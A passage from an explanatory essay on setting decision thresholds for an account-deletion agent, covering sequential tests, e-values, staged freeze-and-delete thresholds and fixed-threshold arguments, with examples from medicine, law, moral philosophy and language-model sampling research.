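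The agent does need the right prior and the right likelihood ratios. If it wrongly starts at a 50% probability of fraud, it needs a running ratio of only 19 and deletes at a lead of three. One honest account in 27 reaches that lead. The agent is then 96.4% sure that each account it deletes is fraudulent, but only 75% of them are.

Significance tests don't have this protection. A researcher who tests once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. If she tests again each time more data comes in and stops at the first significant result, each extra look at the data raises that chance. The figures below assume normally distributed measurements and equally spaced looks.

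| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

A researcher who repeats a significance test after every new observation, and never stops collecting data, is certain to find a significant result eventually. An agent that ran such a test on each account after every new login, and deleted the account once the result was significant, would delete every honest account that stayed open long enough.

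Medical researchers faced this problem when they wanted to stop trials early if a treatment was clearly working. Stuart Pocock's correction uses the same stricter significance level at every look, about 1.6% for a trial with five looks, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a level that starts extremely strict and relaxes with each look. With five looks, it is about 0.0005% at the first, 0.13% at the second and 4.1% at the last. A trial can then stop early only on overwhelming evidence, but its final test is only slightly stricter than the 5% test it would have used without the earlier looks. In their original form, both corrections require researchers to fix the number of looks in advance, which an agent that handles alerts as they come in usually can't do.

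E-values remove that restriction. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio is the simplest example. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after staking $1 against the hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. She can't expect to profit from betting against a true hypothesis, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false. A researcher can multiply the e-values from successive independent experiments, even if the results of one determined whether anyone ran the next. If she rejects the hypothesis when the running product reaches 20, then by Ville's inequality she has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it if it is true. But she will often need more data than she would for a single test planned in advance.

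When signs may depend on each other, an agent can also combine them cautiously by averaging their e-values, because the average is a valid e-value whatever the dependence. If six alerts each have a ratio of 3, their average is 3 and their product is 729. The average is exactly right if all six are copies of one alert, but it discards nearly all the evidence if they are independent. An agent that can find out where its alerts come from should therefore do so instead of averaging.

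### Sequential tests for language models

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses these ideas to monitor AI agents as they work. A second model, called a verifier, scores each step an agent takes, and the monitor stops runs that seem likely to fail. After each step, the monitor updates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores so far are among failed runs with how probable they are among successful ones. Because these probabilities aren't known exactly, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs.

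When the ratios are estimates, Ville's threshold no longer guarantees that false alarms stay within the chosen limit. In tests, they stayed within it on one set of questions but exceeded it on two others. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest ratio that each past successful run reached, and set the threshold high enough that few of those runs would have crossed it. The table gives results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, when the monitor was allowed to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded.

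| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from past runs | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |

Recalibrating the verifier's scores was not enough to keep false alarms within the limit. A score can be right on average at each step and still fall below the cut-off at least once in many good runs.

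A 40% limit may be acceptable for a monitor that saves computing time, but not for one that deletes accounts. The method also requires more past cases as the limit gets stricter. By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, an operator would need records of at least 727 honest accounts to have 95% assurance that at most 1 in 243 honest accounts would ever trigger a deletion.

Most other applications concern how many times to ask a language model the same question. In self-consistency, a program samples perhaps 40 answers and takes the most common one. If the first few agree, the rest may be unnecessary. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains a stopping rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. The program compares the two leading answers, starting from the assumption that every split between them is equally likely, and computes the probability that the current leader would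 keep its majority if sampling went on forever. It stops when that probability passes a threshold such as 95%, which takes four answers if all four agree.

The 95% figure is correct on average if the splits follow that assumption, but it can be badly wrong for a particular question. If a model gives two answers almost equally often, the rule will declare a leader within 20 samples about a third of the time, and nearly half of those leaders will be the one the model gives less often. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that the rule's threshold doesn't necessarily bound the chance of error, and describes an alternative that uses the same kind of mathematics as Ville's inequality. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* runs Aggarwal's test alongside others and stops as soon as any of them passes, which gives a wrong answer more chances to be accepted.

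Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, criticize the same rule for repeated peeking and replace it with Wald's test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, their version used 86% fewer tokens (the units of text a model produces) than taking 40 answers every time, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.7%. On school mathematics problems, it used 89% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.5%. But their settings lose most of the protection of Wald's test. They test whether the leading answer has a share of 50% or 50.01%, so each answer for the leader has a likelihood ratio of 1.0002, and 40 in a row bring the running ratio to only 1.008. An upper boundary low enough to cross within 40 answers therefore provides almost no guarantee. These results show that the first few answers are usually enough on these questions, but they aren't a reason to trust the test in a hard case.

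*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer and stops when one answer has collected enough probability. Across five sets of reasoning problems, this cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer methods with guarantees that hold whenever the program stops. One certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, and another that it is the single most common answer. All these methods establish only which answer the model tends to give, so if the model makes the same mistake every time, a sequential test will quickly confirm that mistake.

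*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the account agent's. Its system must decide between two possibilities, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, and can consult several language models that differ in price, speed and accuracy. It updates a likelihood ratio after each answer, choosing which model to query next, and stops when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries. Li and colleagues prove that two models are nearly enough when the required error rate is very low. One should be efficient at confirming the first possibility and the other at confirming the second, and the system queries the one suited to whichever possibility the evidence currently favours.

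They also prove that if each answer is only weak evidence, the best plan with a fixed number of queries needs four times as many queries as the best sequential plan. A fixed plan has to be long enough to allow for an unlucky run of answers, and the system makes every query even when the first few answers settle the matter. This is the most direct result in favor of collecting weak reasons one at a time, provided the agent keeps a running total.

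The proofs assume that each answer is independent of the earlier ones once the truth is fixed. Li and colleagues tested their rule with 18 models on 1,084 mathematics tasks, but they simulated independent answers from each model's measured accuracy. A real model that misjudges a solution once will often misjudge it again, so its second answer adds less evidence than the proofs assume.

### When the boundaries should close in

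Constant boundaries are best when the agent's options for further checking stay the same over time. An agent that has run twenty checks is then in the same position as one that has run two and has the same credence, because both can run as many more checks as they like with the same effort per check. Under a deadline, the agent that has run twenty checks has fewer left, so constant boundaries are no longer best.

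Suppose each check lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and the agent must make its final decision when it runs out of checks. Working backward from that deadline gives the best boundaries.

| Checks left | Close the case at odds of | Delete at odds of |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1:27 (3.6%) | 729:1 (99.9%) |
| 3 | 1:3 (25%) | 729:1 (99.9%) |
| 2 | 1:1 (50%) | 243:1 (99.6%) |
| 1 | 3:1 (75%) | 81:1 (98.8%) |
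| 0 | 9:1 (90%) | 27:1 (96.4%) |

The agent's threshold for deleting falls as it uses up its checks, because it has less to gain from waiting. With no checks left, it should delete at any odds above 19:1, and the lowest such odds it can reach are 27:1. The lower boundary rises as well, because an agent with one check left can't get from 3:1 to 19:1 whatever the result.

An agent that keeps its opening threshold of 729:1 until the deadline will not delete an account when the odds of fraud are 243:1. Of every 244 such accounts, 243 are fraudulent, and deleting them all would gain 224 units. This is wrongful withholding, and it happens because the agent kept a threshold that was correct when it started.

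The loss depends on which constant threshold the agent uses. An account that starts at 50% with six checks available is worth 0.185 units on average under the closing boundaries, after deducting the checks. If the agent insists on 729:1 throughout, the account is worth 0.064, even if the agent gives up as soon as it can no longer reach that threshold. If the agent deletes as soon as it passes 0.95, the account is worth 0.066, because the agent ignores checks it could still run. A constant threshold of 81:1 does almost as well as the closing one, at 0.176. An operator who can't program a moving threshold may therefore lose little with a constant one, but has to choose it with the deadline in mind.

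Peter Frazier and Angela Yu showed in 2008 that the best threshold also falls steadily over time for many kinds of uncertain deadline. An account agent often faces such a deadline, because it can't tell when a fraudster will empty the account and disappear.

Growing losses from delay have a similar effect. Suppose waiting for a check causes a loss of 0.01 today but will cause a loss of 0.3 by Friday, because the fraudster is reaching more customers every day. The agent should move from the boundaries suited to a loss of 0.01 toward the point where no check is worth the delay. At any given time, its boundaries should be somewhat narrower than the current loss alone would justify, because later checks will cause larger losses. Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues estimated in 2012 how people and monkeys value their time when judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. The loss they attached to watching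 longer appeared to stay constant briefly and then rise, in which case the best policy is to lower the threshold over time.

Li and colleagues also let the penalty for waiting rise faster and faster, but their boundaries don't move because they treat the error rate as a fixed requirement. A rising penalty can therefore change which model the system queries, but not how confident the system must be. This suits an operator who has promised customers a certain error rate. An agent trying to get the best result from each account should instead let the threshold fall.

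The third reason for closing boundaries is doubt about the evidence itself. Suppose that the checks work as described for half of all accounts, but are uninformative for the other half, coming out unfavorable half the time whether or not the account is fraudulent. The agent doesn't know which kind of account it has. If ten checks split five to five, the probability that they are informative drops from 50% to 19%. The agent's credence in fraud also no longer depends only on the lead. Starting from 10%, it rises to 48% after five unfavorable results and no favorable ones, but only to 14% after fifteen unfavorable and ten favorable results, which give the same lead.

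If an agent has run many checks without reaching a decision, its checks are probably poor and the next one will probably add little. It has less to gain from continuing than an agent that reached the same credence after a few checks, so it should usually be willing to stop with less certainty. If it stops with a credence below 0.95 (odds of 19:1), it should leave the account alone, because doubt about the evidence never justifies a deletion below that threshold.

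The amount of evidence an agent should require before deciding doesn't always fall over time. If a much better check will become available on Thursday, the agent should require more evidence on Wednesday than it did on Monday, because it now has less time to wait for that check.

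## What changes when there are several thresholds instead of one?

So far the agent could delete an account, leave it alone or keep checking. Most services can also freeze an account, which stops the owner from logging in or moving money but keeps every file, and the operator can lift the freeze later. An agent with this option needs staged thresholds, a series in which each threshold is for a stronger and less reversible action than the one before.

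### Comparing all the options

Suppose freezing a fraudulent account gains 0.8, because it stops most of the harm, and freezing an honest one loses 1.2, because it locks the owner out for a while. Deletion still gains 1 or loses 19. At credence *p*, the three choices are worth:

leave alone: 0

freeze: *p* × 0.8 − (1 − *p*) × 1.2

delete: *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 19

The agent should take the action with the highest expected value. Freezing beats leaving the account alone once the odds of fraud reach 1.2/0.8, or 1.5 to 1, which is a credence of 60%. Deletion now has to beat freezing. It gains 0.2 more than freezing if the account is fraudulent and loses 17.8 more if it is honest, so the odds must reach 17.8/0.2, or 89 to 1, which is a credence of 98.9%. Both credences come from C/(B + C), with B and C measured against the next milder action.

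| Signs seen | Credence in fraud | Value of freezing | Value of deleting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −0.70 | −14 | leave alone |
| 2 | 50% | −0.20 | −9 | leave alone |
| 3 | 75% | +0.30 | −4 | freeze |
| 4 | 90% | +0.60 | −1 | freeze |
| 5 | 96.4% | +0.73 | +0.29 | freeze |
| 6 | 98.8% | +0.78 | +0.76 | freeze |
| 7 | 99.6% | +0.79 | +0.92 | delete |

The agent first acts at the third sign instead of the fifth, and it deletes at the seventh instead of the fifth, so some of the protection arrives earlier and the irreversible step becomes rarer. An agent that kept its old threshold of 0.95 would delete at the fifth sign and gain 0.29 on average, compared with 0.73 from freezing. Although deletion itself hasn't changed, the old threshold is wrong because it compares deletion with doing nothing, which is no longer the best alternative. Kaplow (2012) makes the same point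 about medicine in *Burden of Proof*: whether a doctor should operate depends partly on what other treatments there are.

In the earlier example of a million accounts, 252 show five signs. Deleting them gains 72 units, and freezing them gains about 184. If the agent freezes accounts at the third sign, it freezes 3,600, of which 2,700 are fraudulent, for a net gain of 1,080 units. But this locks out 900 honest owners, while the old rule would have deleted the accounts of 9. The combined loss to honest owners rises from 171 units to 1,080. The freeze is still worthwhile because it prevents 2,160 units of harm, but an operator who looks only at the number of deletions will miss the loss to honest customers.

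The two thresholds move toward each other as the freeze becomes more harmful.

| Loss from freezing an honest account | Freeze from | Delete from | Signs needed to freeze | Signs needed to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 98.9% | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 98.5% | 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 93.8% | 97.2% | 5 | 6 |
| 15.2 | 95% | 95% | 5 | 5 |

At 15.2, freezing is no longer the best choice at any credence, and the agent is back to the single threshold of 0.95. Freezing an online shop on its busiest day of the year might come close to this. A milder action therefore deserves its own stage only if its loss when the agent is wrong, relative to its gain when the agent is right, is much smaller than deletion's.

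A freeze can also reduce the loss from waiting for more evidence. Suppose a decisive check arrives in a week, and leaving the account open until then loses half the benefit of deletion. The agent then needs odds of 38 to 1 to delete at once, as in the earlier table on delay. Now suppose a week's freeze cuts that loss to a fifth of the benefit, but does an honest owner harm equal to another fifth. Freezing the account during the wait is then better than leaving it open if the agent's credence is above 40%. The odds needed for immediate deletion rise to 94 to 1, because the agent gives up less by waiting.

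### What the second stage has to remember

Using several thresholds works only if the agent carries its evidence from one stage to the next. Suppose one process freezes accounts and another deletes them, and the second starts each case at 10%, the rate of fraud among all accounts. It must multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 801 to reach the 89 to 1 needed for deletion. Each sign triples the odds, so six new signs multiply them by only 729, and the process needs a seventh. The first process has already used three signs, so the two use ten in total when seven would have been enough.

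An account with nine signs therefore stays frozen. The deletion process has received only six of them, so it calculates odds of 81 to 1, just short of its threshold. All nine signs together give odds of 2,187 to 1. This is the mistake of starting again from the prior, and it is easy to overlook here because the agent has already acted by freezing the account.

The opposite mistake is to count the first stage's evidence twice. A reviewer who reads "frozen for suspected fraud" may treat the freeze as new evidence about the owner, separate from the three signs that caused it. If the reviewer multiplies the odds by 27 for the signs and by another 27 for the freeze, one more sign appears to raise the odds to 243 to 1, and the reviewer deletes the account. The correct credence after four signs is 90%, and deleting the account at that credence loses 1 unit on average.

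A deletion process that has lost the list of signs can still reach the correct total if it starts from the share of frozen accounts that turn out to be fraudulent. In the example, that share is 75% when the freeze begins, so the process needs four new signs, for the correct total of seven. Kaplow (2013) notes in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that a prior can be understood this way, as the probability produced by evidence from an earlier stage.

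### Treat, test or do nothing

The intermediate option can be a test rather than a milder action, as in Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, called the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one, called the test-treatment threshold.

Both thresholds depend on how accurate the test is and what it costs. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, set out the derivation, which works equally well for an account agent that can order a check. Let the check flag a share *s* of fraudulent accounts and a share *f* of honest ones, at a cost of *k*, and leave freezing aside. Checking first, and deleting only if the check flags the account, is worth:

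*p* × *s* × B − (1 − *p*) × *f* × C − *k*

Setting this equal to zero, the value of leaving the account alone, gives the testing threshold:

(*f* × C + *k*) / (*f* × C + *s* × B)

Setting it equal to the value of deleting without a check, *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C, gives the test-treatment threshold:

((1 − *f*) × C − *k*) / ((1 − *f*) × C + (1 − *s*) × B)

Suppose the check flags 90% of fraudulent accounts and 1% of honest ones, with the usual payoffs of 1 and 19.

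| Cost of the check | Run the check from | Delete without a check from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 22.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.2 | 35.8% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 63.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.85 | never | 95% |

The option to check replaces the single threshold of 0.95 with two thresholds, which move closer together as the penalty for checking increases. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent should order the check after the first warning sign.

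When the check is free, the likelihood ratios of its two results determine the split, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes for tuberculosis. A flag multiplies the odds by 90, so it can raise any odds above 19/90 past 19 to 1. A clear result multiplies them by about 0.1, so it can lower any odds up to about 188 to 1 below 19 to 1. Outside that range, neither result would change the decision.

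Malaria can kill young children and is cheap to treat, so the threshold for treating it is low. Where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever alone justifies treating a child. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that a rapid test splits this threshold in two as well, because the clinician must first decide whether to test.

The formulas assume that a test has just two results, but many tests return a score. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating such a test as a yes or no leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off for the score depends on how probable the disease was beforehand. Suppose the account check's flags come in two strengths. A strong flag appears on 60% of fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of honest ones, and a mild flag on 30% and 0.9%, which add up to the 90% and 1% used above.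 An agent that has 10% credence that an account is fraudulent and deletes on any flag loses 0.08 per account checked, even if the check is free. If it deletes only on a strong flag, it gains 0.04. Provided it does this, the check is worth running even on an account with no warning signs.

### Why each stage depends on the others

Lawsuits also go through stages. In an American civil case, a judge may dismiss the complaint at the outset, end the case by summary judgment after the parties have exchanged evidence, or let it go to trial. Each stage produces information but imposes costs on the court and the defendant. In *Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2013) asks how strong a case must be to continue at each stage, and finds that the correct standard for one stage depends on the other stages.

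Later stages should tend to be more lenient if the first stage is strict, because the cases that survive are stronger on average, and stricter if the first stage is lenient. The first stage should let fewer cases through if later stages will find defendants liable too easily. But Kaplow points out that when the final stage is strict, a lenient first stage may only waste money, since most of the cases that continue will fail in the end.

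This can happen to the account agent. Suppose it has seen two signs, so its credence is 50%, and the check described above costs 0.2. If the operator deletes every account at this credence that the check flags, running the check is worth 0.155. Now suppose the operator deletes only at 99.9%. A flag raises the agent's odds to 90 to 1, a credence of about 98.9%, which is never enough for the operator to delete the account. The stricter deletion threshold has made the earlier check pointless, since running it now loses 0.2 and achieves nothing, so an agent that can't freeze the account should stop investigating.

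Kaplow gives several reasons why standards might rise from stage to stage, as people usually assume they should, and several why they might not. By a late stage the court has learned much of what it can, so another round of evidence is less likely to be worth its cost, which favors stopping weak cases. But the court and the parties have also spent much of the money by then, and after a trial there are no further costs to save. It can therefore make sense to require stronger evidence to hold a trial than to win one.

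Suppose, as a simplified case, that a correct finding of liability gains 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a court can't find anyone liable without a trial. Trials reach the right verdict 90% of the time and cost 0.5. By the formula for the testing threshold, the case should go to trial only if the claim is at least 60% likely to be true. After a trial, the court should find for the plaintiff if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. A claim that is 55% likely before trial is therefore too weak to try, although a court should uphold a claim it considers 55% likely after a trial.

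The order of the stages also matters. Kaplow's rough rule is to put the steps that reveal the most for their cost first, as doctors generally do. Later steps then cost more and reveal less, so the standard for continuing tends to rise. A system that starts with its expensive and uninformative steps may need a standard that falls. Böttcher and Felder consider two medical tests that must both be positive before a doctor treats. They show that swapping the tests doesn't change who gets treated, if the results are independent given the patient's true condition. The order changes only how often the doctor needs the second test, so it helps to start with a test that is cheap and seldom positive.

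Splitting one stage into two creates a chance to stop halfway, but it may also duplicate work. In one of Kaplow's examples, collecting all the evidence together costs 10, while collecting it in two parts costs 6 for each. Stopping after the first part therefore saves 4, but continuing to the second costs an extra 2. The split lowers the average cost only if more than a third of cases end after the first part.

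Even within one stage, a single cut-off for the strength of the evidence can be wrong. In Kaplow's illustration, a case with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 should continue because its circumstances require only 1.8, while a case with a ratio of 3.7 should end because its circumstances require 5.6. Continuing might require one witness in the first case and a search through a huge organization's documents in the second. Kaplow compares this to an invasive medical test that is unusually dangerous for one patient. She may reasonably go without the test even though she is slightly more likely to be ill than another patient who takes it.

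The American Supreme Court faced the hardest form of the problem in two decisions, in 2007 and 2009, which require a complaint to be "plausible" before the case can continue. A low standard means groundless suits can impose enormous costs on blameless defendants, but a high one requires plaintiffs to already have evidence that only the defendant holds and that they could obtain only if the case continued. An operator creates the same trap if it requires proof of identity fraud before the agent can freeze an account, but lets the agent demand identity documents only from owners of frozen accounts. The first threshold has to be low enough to meet with the evidence available at that point.

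Most of Kaplow's analysis of stages concerns deterrence, as does his objection to the basic formula. He says the problem is much simpler, and closely resembles medical testing, for licenses, mergers and drug approvals, where the decision mainly determines what happens next. A single deletion is closer to these cases than to deterrence.

He also asks why legal systems often end weak cases early but seldom decide strong ones early. His main explanation is that police, prosecutors and agencies usually lack the authority to impose a penalty themselves. That explanation doesn't apply to an agent that is allowed to delete accounts. If the first sign it sees has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, its odds go from 1:9 to about 111:1, which is past both thresholds. Unless it expects to learn more soon, it should delete the account without freezing it first. Under staged thresholds, an agent takes the action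 that suits its present credence and doesn't have to try milder ones first.

### Too many gates

Operators can easily add too many safeguards because each new one looks harmless. Suppose a deletion must pass five checks, each of which lets through 80% of justified deletions. If the checks are independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of justified deletions pass all five. Someone who runs one of the checks sees it block one justified deletion in five and may think that is acceptable for the added safety. For 90% of justified deletions to pass all five, each check would have to let through about 98% of them.

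Böttcher and Felder give this product as the general rule for tests in series, and add that results may be correlated in practice. Correlated gates block fewer good cases, but they are also less useful as safeguards. Five gates that always agree would pass 80% of good cases, and four of them could be removed without changing any decision.

A series of gates allows an action only if every gate is passed, so it discards most of the evidence the gates provide. Suppose each gate independently passes 80% of fraudulent accounts and 20% of honest ones, and the agent starts with a 75% credence in fraud after seeing three signs. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a failure has a ratio of 1/4. Four passes and one failure multiply the odds of fraud by 64, from 3 to 1 up to 192 to 1. The resulting credence of 99.5% is enough to justify deleting the account even when the agent could freeze it instead,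 but the one failure blocks the deletion.

An agent that pooled the five results would delete an account whenever at least four were passes. It would delete 74% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.7% of the honest ones, while requiring all five to pass deletes 33% and 0.03%. If the agent can't freeze accounts, and there are 3,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest ones, pooling gains 2,084 units and unanimity gains 977. The difference is smaller if the accounts are already frozen, because a blocked deletion leaves the freeze in place. Pooling then adds 323 units to what the freeze has gained, and unanimity adds 191.

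Unanimity is sometimes the right requirement. If the agent starts with a credence of 10%, four passes and one failure raise its odds to only 7 to 1, so it should require all five passes. The number of passes to require therefore depends on the agent's starting credence, which a fixed series of gates doesn't use.

### When nobody lifts the freeze

The low threshold for freezing depends on someone lifting the freeze if the account proves honest. The agent can sometimes do this itself. If a new sign of honesty with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers its credence from 75% to 50%, that is below the 60% threshold and the agent should unfreeze the account. But often no new evidence will arrive unless someone looks for it, and a busy reviewer may regard a frozen account as a problem already solved.

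A freeze that nobody reviews is effectively permanent. The files still exist, but the owner can't use them, and the customers leave just as they would after a deletion. Suppose an honest owner loses the full 19 from such a freeze. If 10% of honest owners' freezes are never reviewed, the average loss from freezing an honest account rises from 1.2 to about 3, and the threshold for freezing rises from 60% to 79%. Three signs stop being enough to justify a freeze once about 7% of honest owners' freezes are never reviewed. If none are ever reviewed, freezing is worse than deletion at every credence above zero, because it does the same harm to honest owners and gives less protection against fraud.

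An operator can limit the damage by having freezes lapse after a set time unless somebody renews them. If an account is frozen at the third sign and then forgotten, a permanent freeze loses 4.15 units on average. A freeze that lapses loses at most 0.3 on average, because at worst a fraudster resumes as though nothing had happened and an honest owner has lost 1.2. Leaving the forgotten account frozen is better than never freezing it only above a credence of about 96%, which is higher than the threshold for deleting an account when no freeze is available.

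## Can a fixed threshold be defended?

The account agent's threshold depends on the payoffs, the harm from waiting, the checks it has left and whether it can freeze the account instead. A fixed threshold ignores all of this. An operator who tells an agent never to delete an account below 95% credence accepts that the number will be too high for some accounts and too low for others, but may still have good reasons for the rule.

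### What a fixed number is good for

One argument for a fixed threshold is that other people can check whether the agent followed it. If the log shows a deletion at a credence of 91%, below the threshold, the agent broke the rule. Under a flexible threshold, the same deletion might have been correct, and to find out, an auditor would have to reconstruct what the agent believed about the customer's files, the fraudster's plans and the chance of further evidence. A fixed threshold also makes the agent's behavior easier for customers to predict.

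A fixed threshold also needs no estimate of the losses in each case, which helps if the agent estimates them badly. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a threshold of 95% leads the agent to delete at the fifth warning sign and gain 72 units. Suppose a flexible agent misjudges the loss from a wrong deletion by a factor of three, half the time too low and half the time too high. When its estimate is too low, its threshold falls to 86%, and it deletes at the fourth sign and loses 900 units. When its estimate is too high, it deletes at the sixth sign and still gains 56. On average it loses about 422 units, almost entirely because of the low estimates.

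This comparison favors the fixed threshold because the real stakes never vary. If every account held a firm's only copy of its invoices, so a wrong deletion lost 99 units, the fixed threshold would lose 648 units, while the correct threshold of 0.99 would gain 13. A fixed threshold makes most sense when the agent's estimates of the stakes vary more than the stakes themselves.

The third reason is that a dishonest argument cannot lower a fixed threshold. Suppose someone who wants a rival's shop deleted persuades the agent that the account is financing a terrible crime, so that a correct deletion would gain 100 units. The flexible threshold drops to 16%, and one warning sign is enough to reach it. With a fixed threshold, the person must still raise the agent's credence in fraud to 95%. A long argument should rarely do this, because ten independent steps that are each 95% probable have only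 a 60% chance of all being true. But if the agent treats each plausible step as certain, its credence will end up near 100%, and the fixed threshold will give no protection.

### When the agent is overconfident

A fixed threshold can also compensate for bad credences if the operator sets it higher than the stakes alone would require. Suppose the agent believes 10% of honest accounts show each warning sign, but the true figure is 15%. Each sign then has a true likelihood ratio of 2, but the agent uses 3. The table compares three rules on a million accounts where a wrong deletion loses 4 units and a million where it loses 19. A right deletion still gains 1.

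| Rule | Result when C = 4 | Result when C = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible threshold, overconfident credence | −1,013 (deletes at 4 signs) | −1,056 (deletes at 5 signs) |
| Fixed threshold of 99.8%, overconfident credence | +6 (deletes at 8 signs) | +2 (deletes at 8 signs) |
| Flexible threshold, corrected credence | +32 (deletes at 6 signs) | +2 (deletes at 8 signs) |

The flexible agent calculates both thresholds correctly but loses heavily, because at five signs it reports 96.4% when the correct figure is 78%. The strict fixed threshold avoids these losses mostly by preventing nearly all deletions. An agent that never deleted anything would score 0, almost as good as the strict threshold's score.

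If an operator has enough past cases to measure the agent's overconfidence, it is better still to correct the agent's credences and set the threshold according to the stakes. The strict fixed threshold is a fallback for an operator who knows that the agent is overconfident but not by how much. If the agent were underconfident, a strict threshold would do harm, because the agent would need even more evidence to act than its reported credence suggests.

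### Doctors who must decide in time

Philosophers have a version of the threshold rule in which a person believes a claim outright once her credence in it is high enough. Outright beliefs are easier to remember and reason with than many separate probabilities, and forming one lets a person stop investigating and act. Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, tested whether simple rules of this kind lead to good decisions under time pressure.

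Huang simulated doctors who each had to find which of 5 to 15 diseases a patient had. At each of up to 100 time steps, a doctor received one test result and updated her credences by Bayes' rule. She treated the patient as soon as her credence in one disease passed her threshold. The right treatment lowered the patient's chance of death, while a wrong treatment and the passage of time both raised it. Between one and five patients shared the same disease, and the doctor's score was the expected number of survivors. Huang ran 3,000 simulations for each type of doctor at each number of possible diseases.

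Some doctors used a fixed threshold of 0.9. Others raised it when they had more patients, typically from 0.85 with one patient to 0.95 with five. Some saved time by considering only the four diseases most probable at the start, and others considered between two and six, depending on the number of patients. A last group also ignored the less likely diseases but required complete certainty about the rest.

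The doctors who required certainty did worst in every setting, and 75% of the time they reached no decision. The other four types had similar average scores, but each did well in different cases. When there were few possible diseases, considering all of them took little extra time, and accuracy mattered most. When there were many, doctors who ignored the less likely ones did considerably better because they decided sooner, even though they sometimes excluded the right disease from the outset. When the case was difficult and the stakes were high, doctors who considered every disease and raised the threshold for more patients did worse than those who considered every disease with a fixed threshold. Those who raised it were more accurate when they reached a decision, but they ran out of time too often.

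This is weaker support for fixed thresholds than it seems. Treating five patients instead of one multiplies the gain from the right treatment and the loss from a wrong one by the same number. The ratio of C to B therefore doesn't change, so the doctors had no reason to raise their thresholds. Huang acknowledges that their caution might be worthwhile if errors were penalized more severely. Indecision is also so dangerous in the simulations that an early guess is often better than no decision. With her settings, an untreated patient's chance of dying reaches at least 86% by the last step, while a wrong treatment given when that chance is 20% raises it only to 60%.

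Huang concludes that no single simple threshold is likely to work well across varied decisions, and that one flexible enough to do so might be too complicated to simplify anyone's reasoning. She expects this to hold under other settings, because it depends only on the fact that different rules suit different cases. This is less of a problem for a software agent, which can easily calculate a new threshold for each account, although an auditor still has to check the calculation.

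### Two skiers

So far the threshold has been meant to get good results on average, but some moral theories need one for another reason. An absolutist holds that certain acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. She can't use C/(B + C), because no gain can compensate for the wrong. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways she might treat an act that might be of the forbidden kind. She could refuse to take any risk, but nearly every act carries some. She could refuse only when she is certain the act is forbidden, but almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply. Or she could set a threshold for acceptable risk.

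*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) gives the best-known objection to a fixed threshold. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. She may kill someone who is acting deliberately, but never someone who is causing the danger innocently. Suppose her threshold is 95%, and each skier is 96% likely to be acting deliberately, independently of the other. She may then shoot each skier, considered separately, but she may not shoot both, because the chance that both are acting deliberately is only about 92%.

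Huemer argues that this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not the agent performs the other, then it should be right to perform both. The principle doesn't apply when the rightness of one act depends on whether she performs the other. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, cutting the second is right only if she leaves the first alone.

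The account agent avoids the paradox as long as its threshold comes from payoffs. If it deletes two accounts that are each 96.4% likely to be fraudulent, the chance that both are fraudulent is 93%. Deleting both is still worthwhile, because each deletion is worth 0.29 units on average and the two together are worth 0.57. The paradox arises only if avoiding any wrongful act takes priority over the benefits.

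The sniper could instead apply her 95% threshold to all her actions taken together, so that the first shot makes the second one wrong. Huemer replies that no large criminal justice system could operate this way, because over millions of trials it is almost certain to punish someone innocent, however cautious each verdict is. If each juror had to stay within a personal limit, the standard of proof would depend on which earlier trials she had sat on. Similarly, an account agent that allowed itself a 5% chance of ever deleting an honest account could make only 51 deletions, even with 99.9% credence that each was correct, but a new copy of the agent could make another 51.

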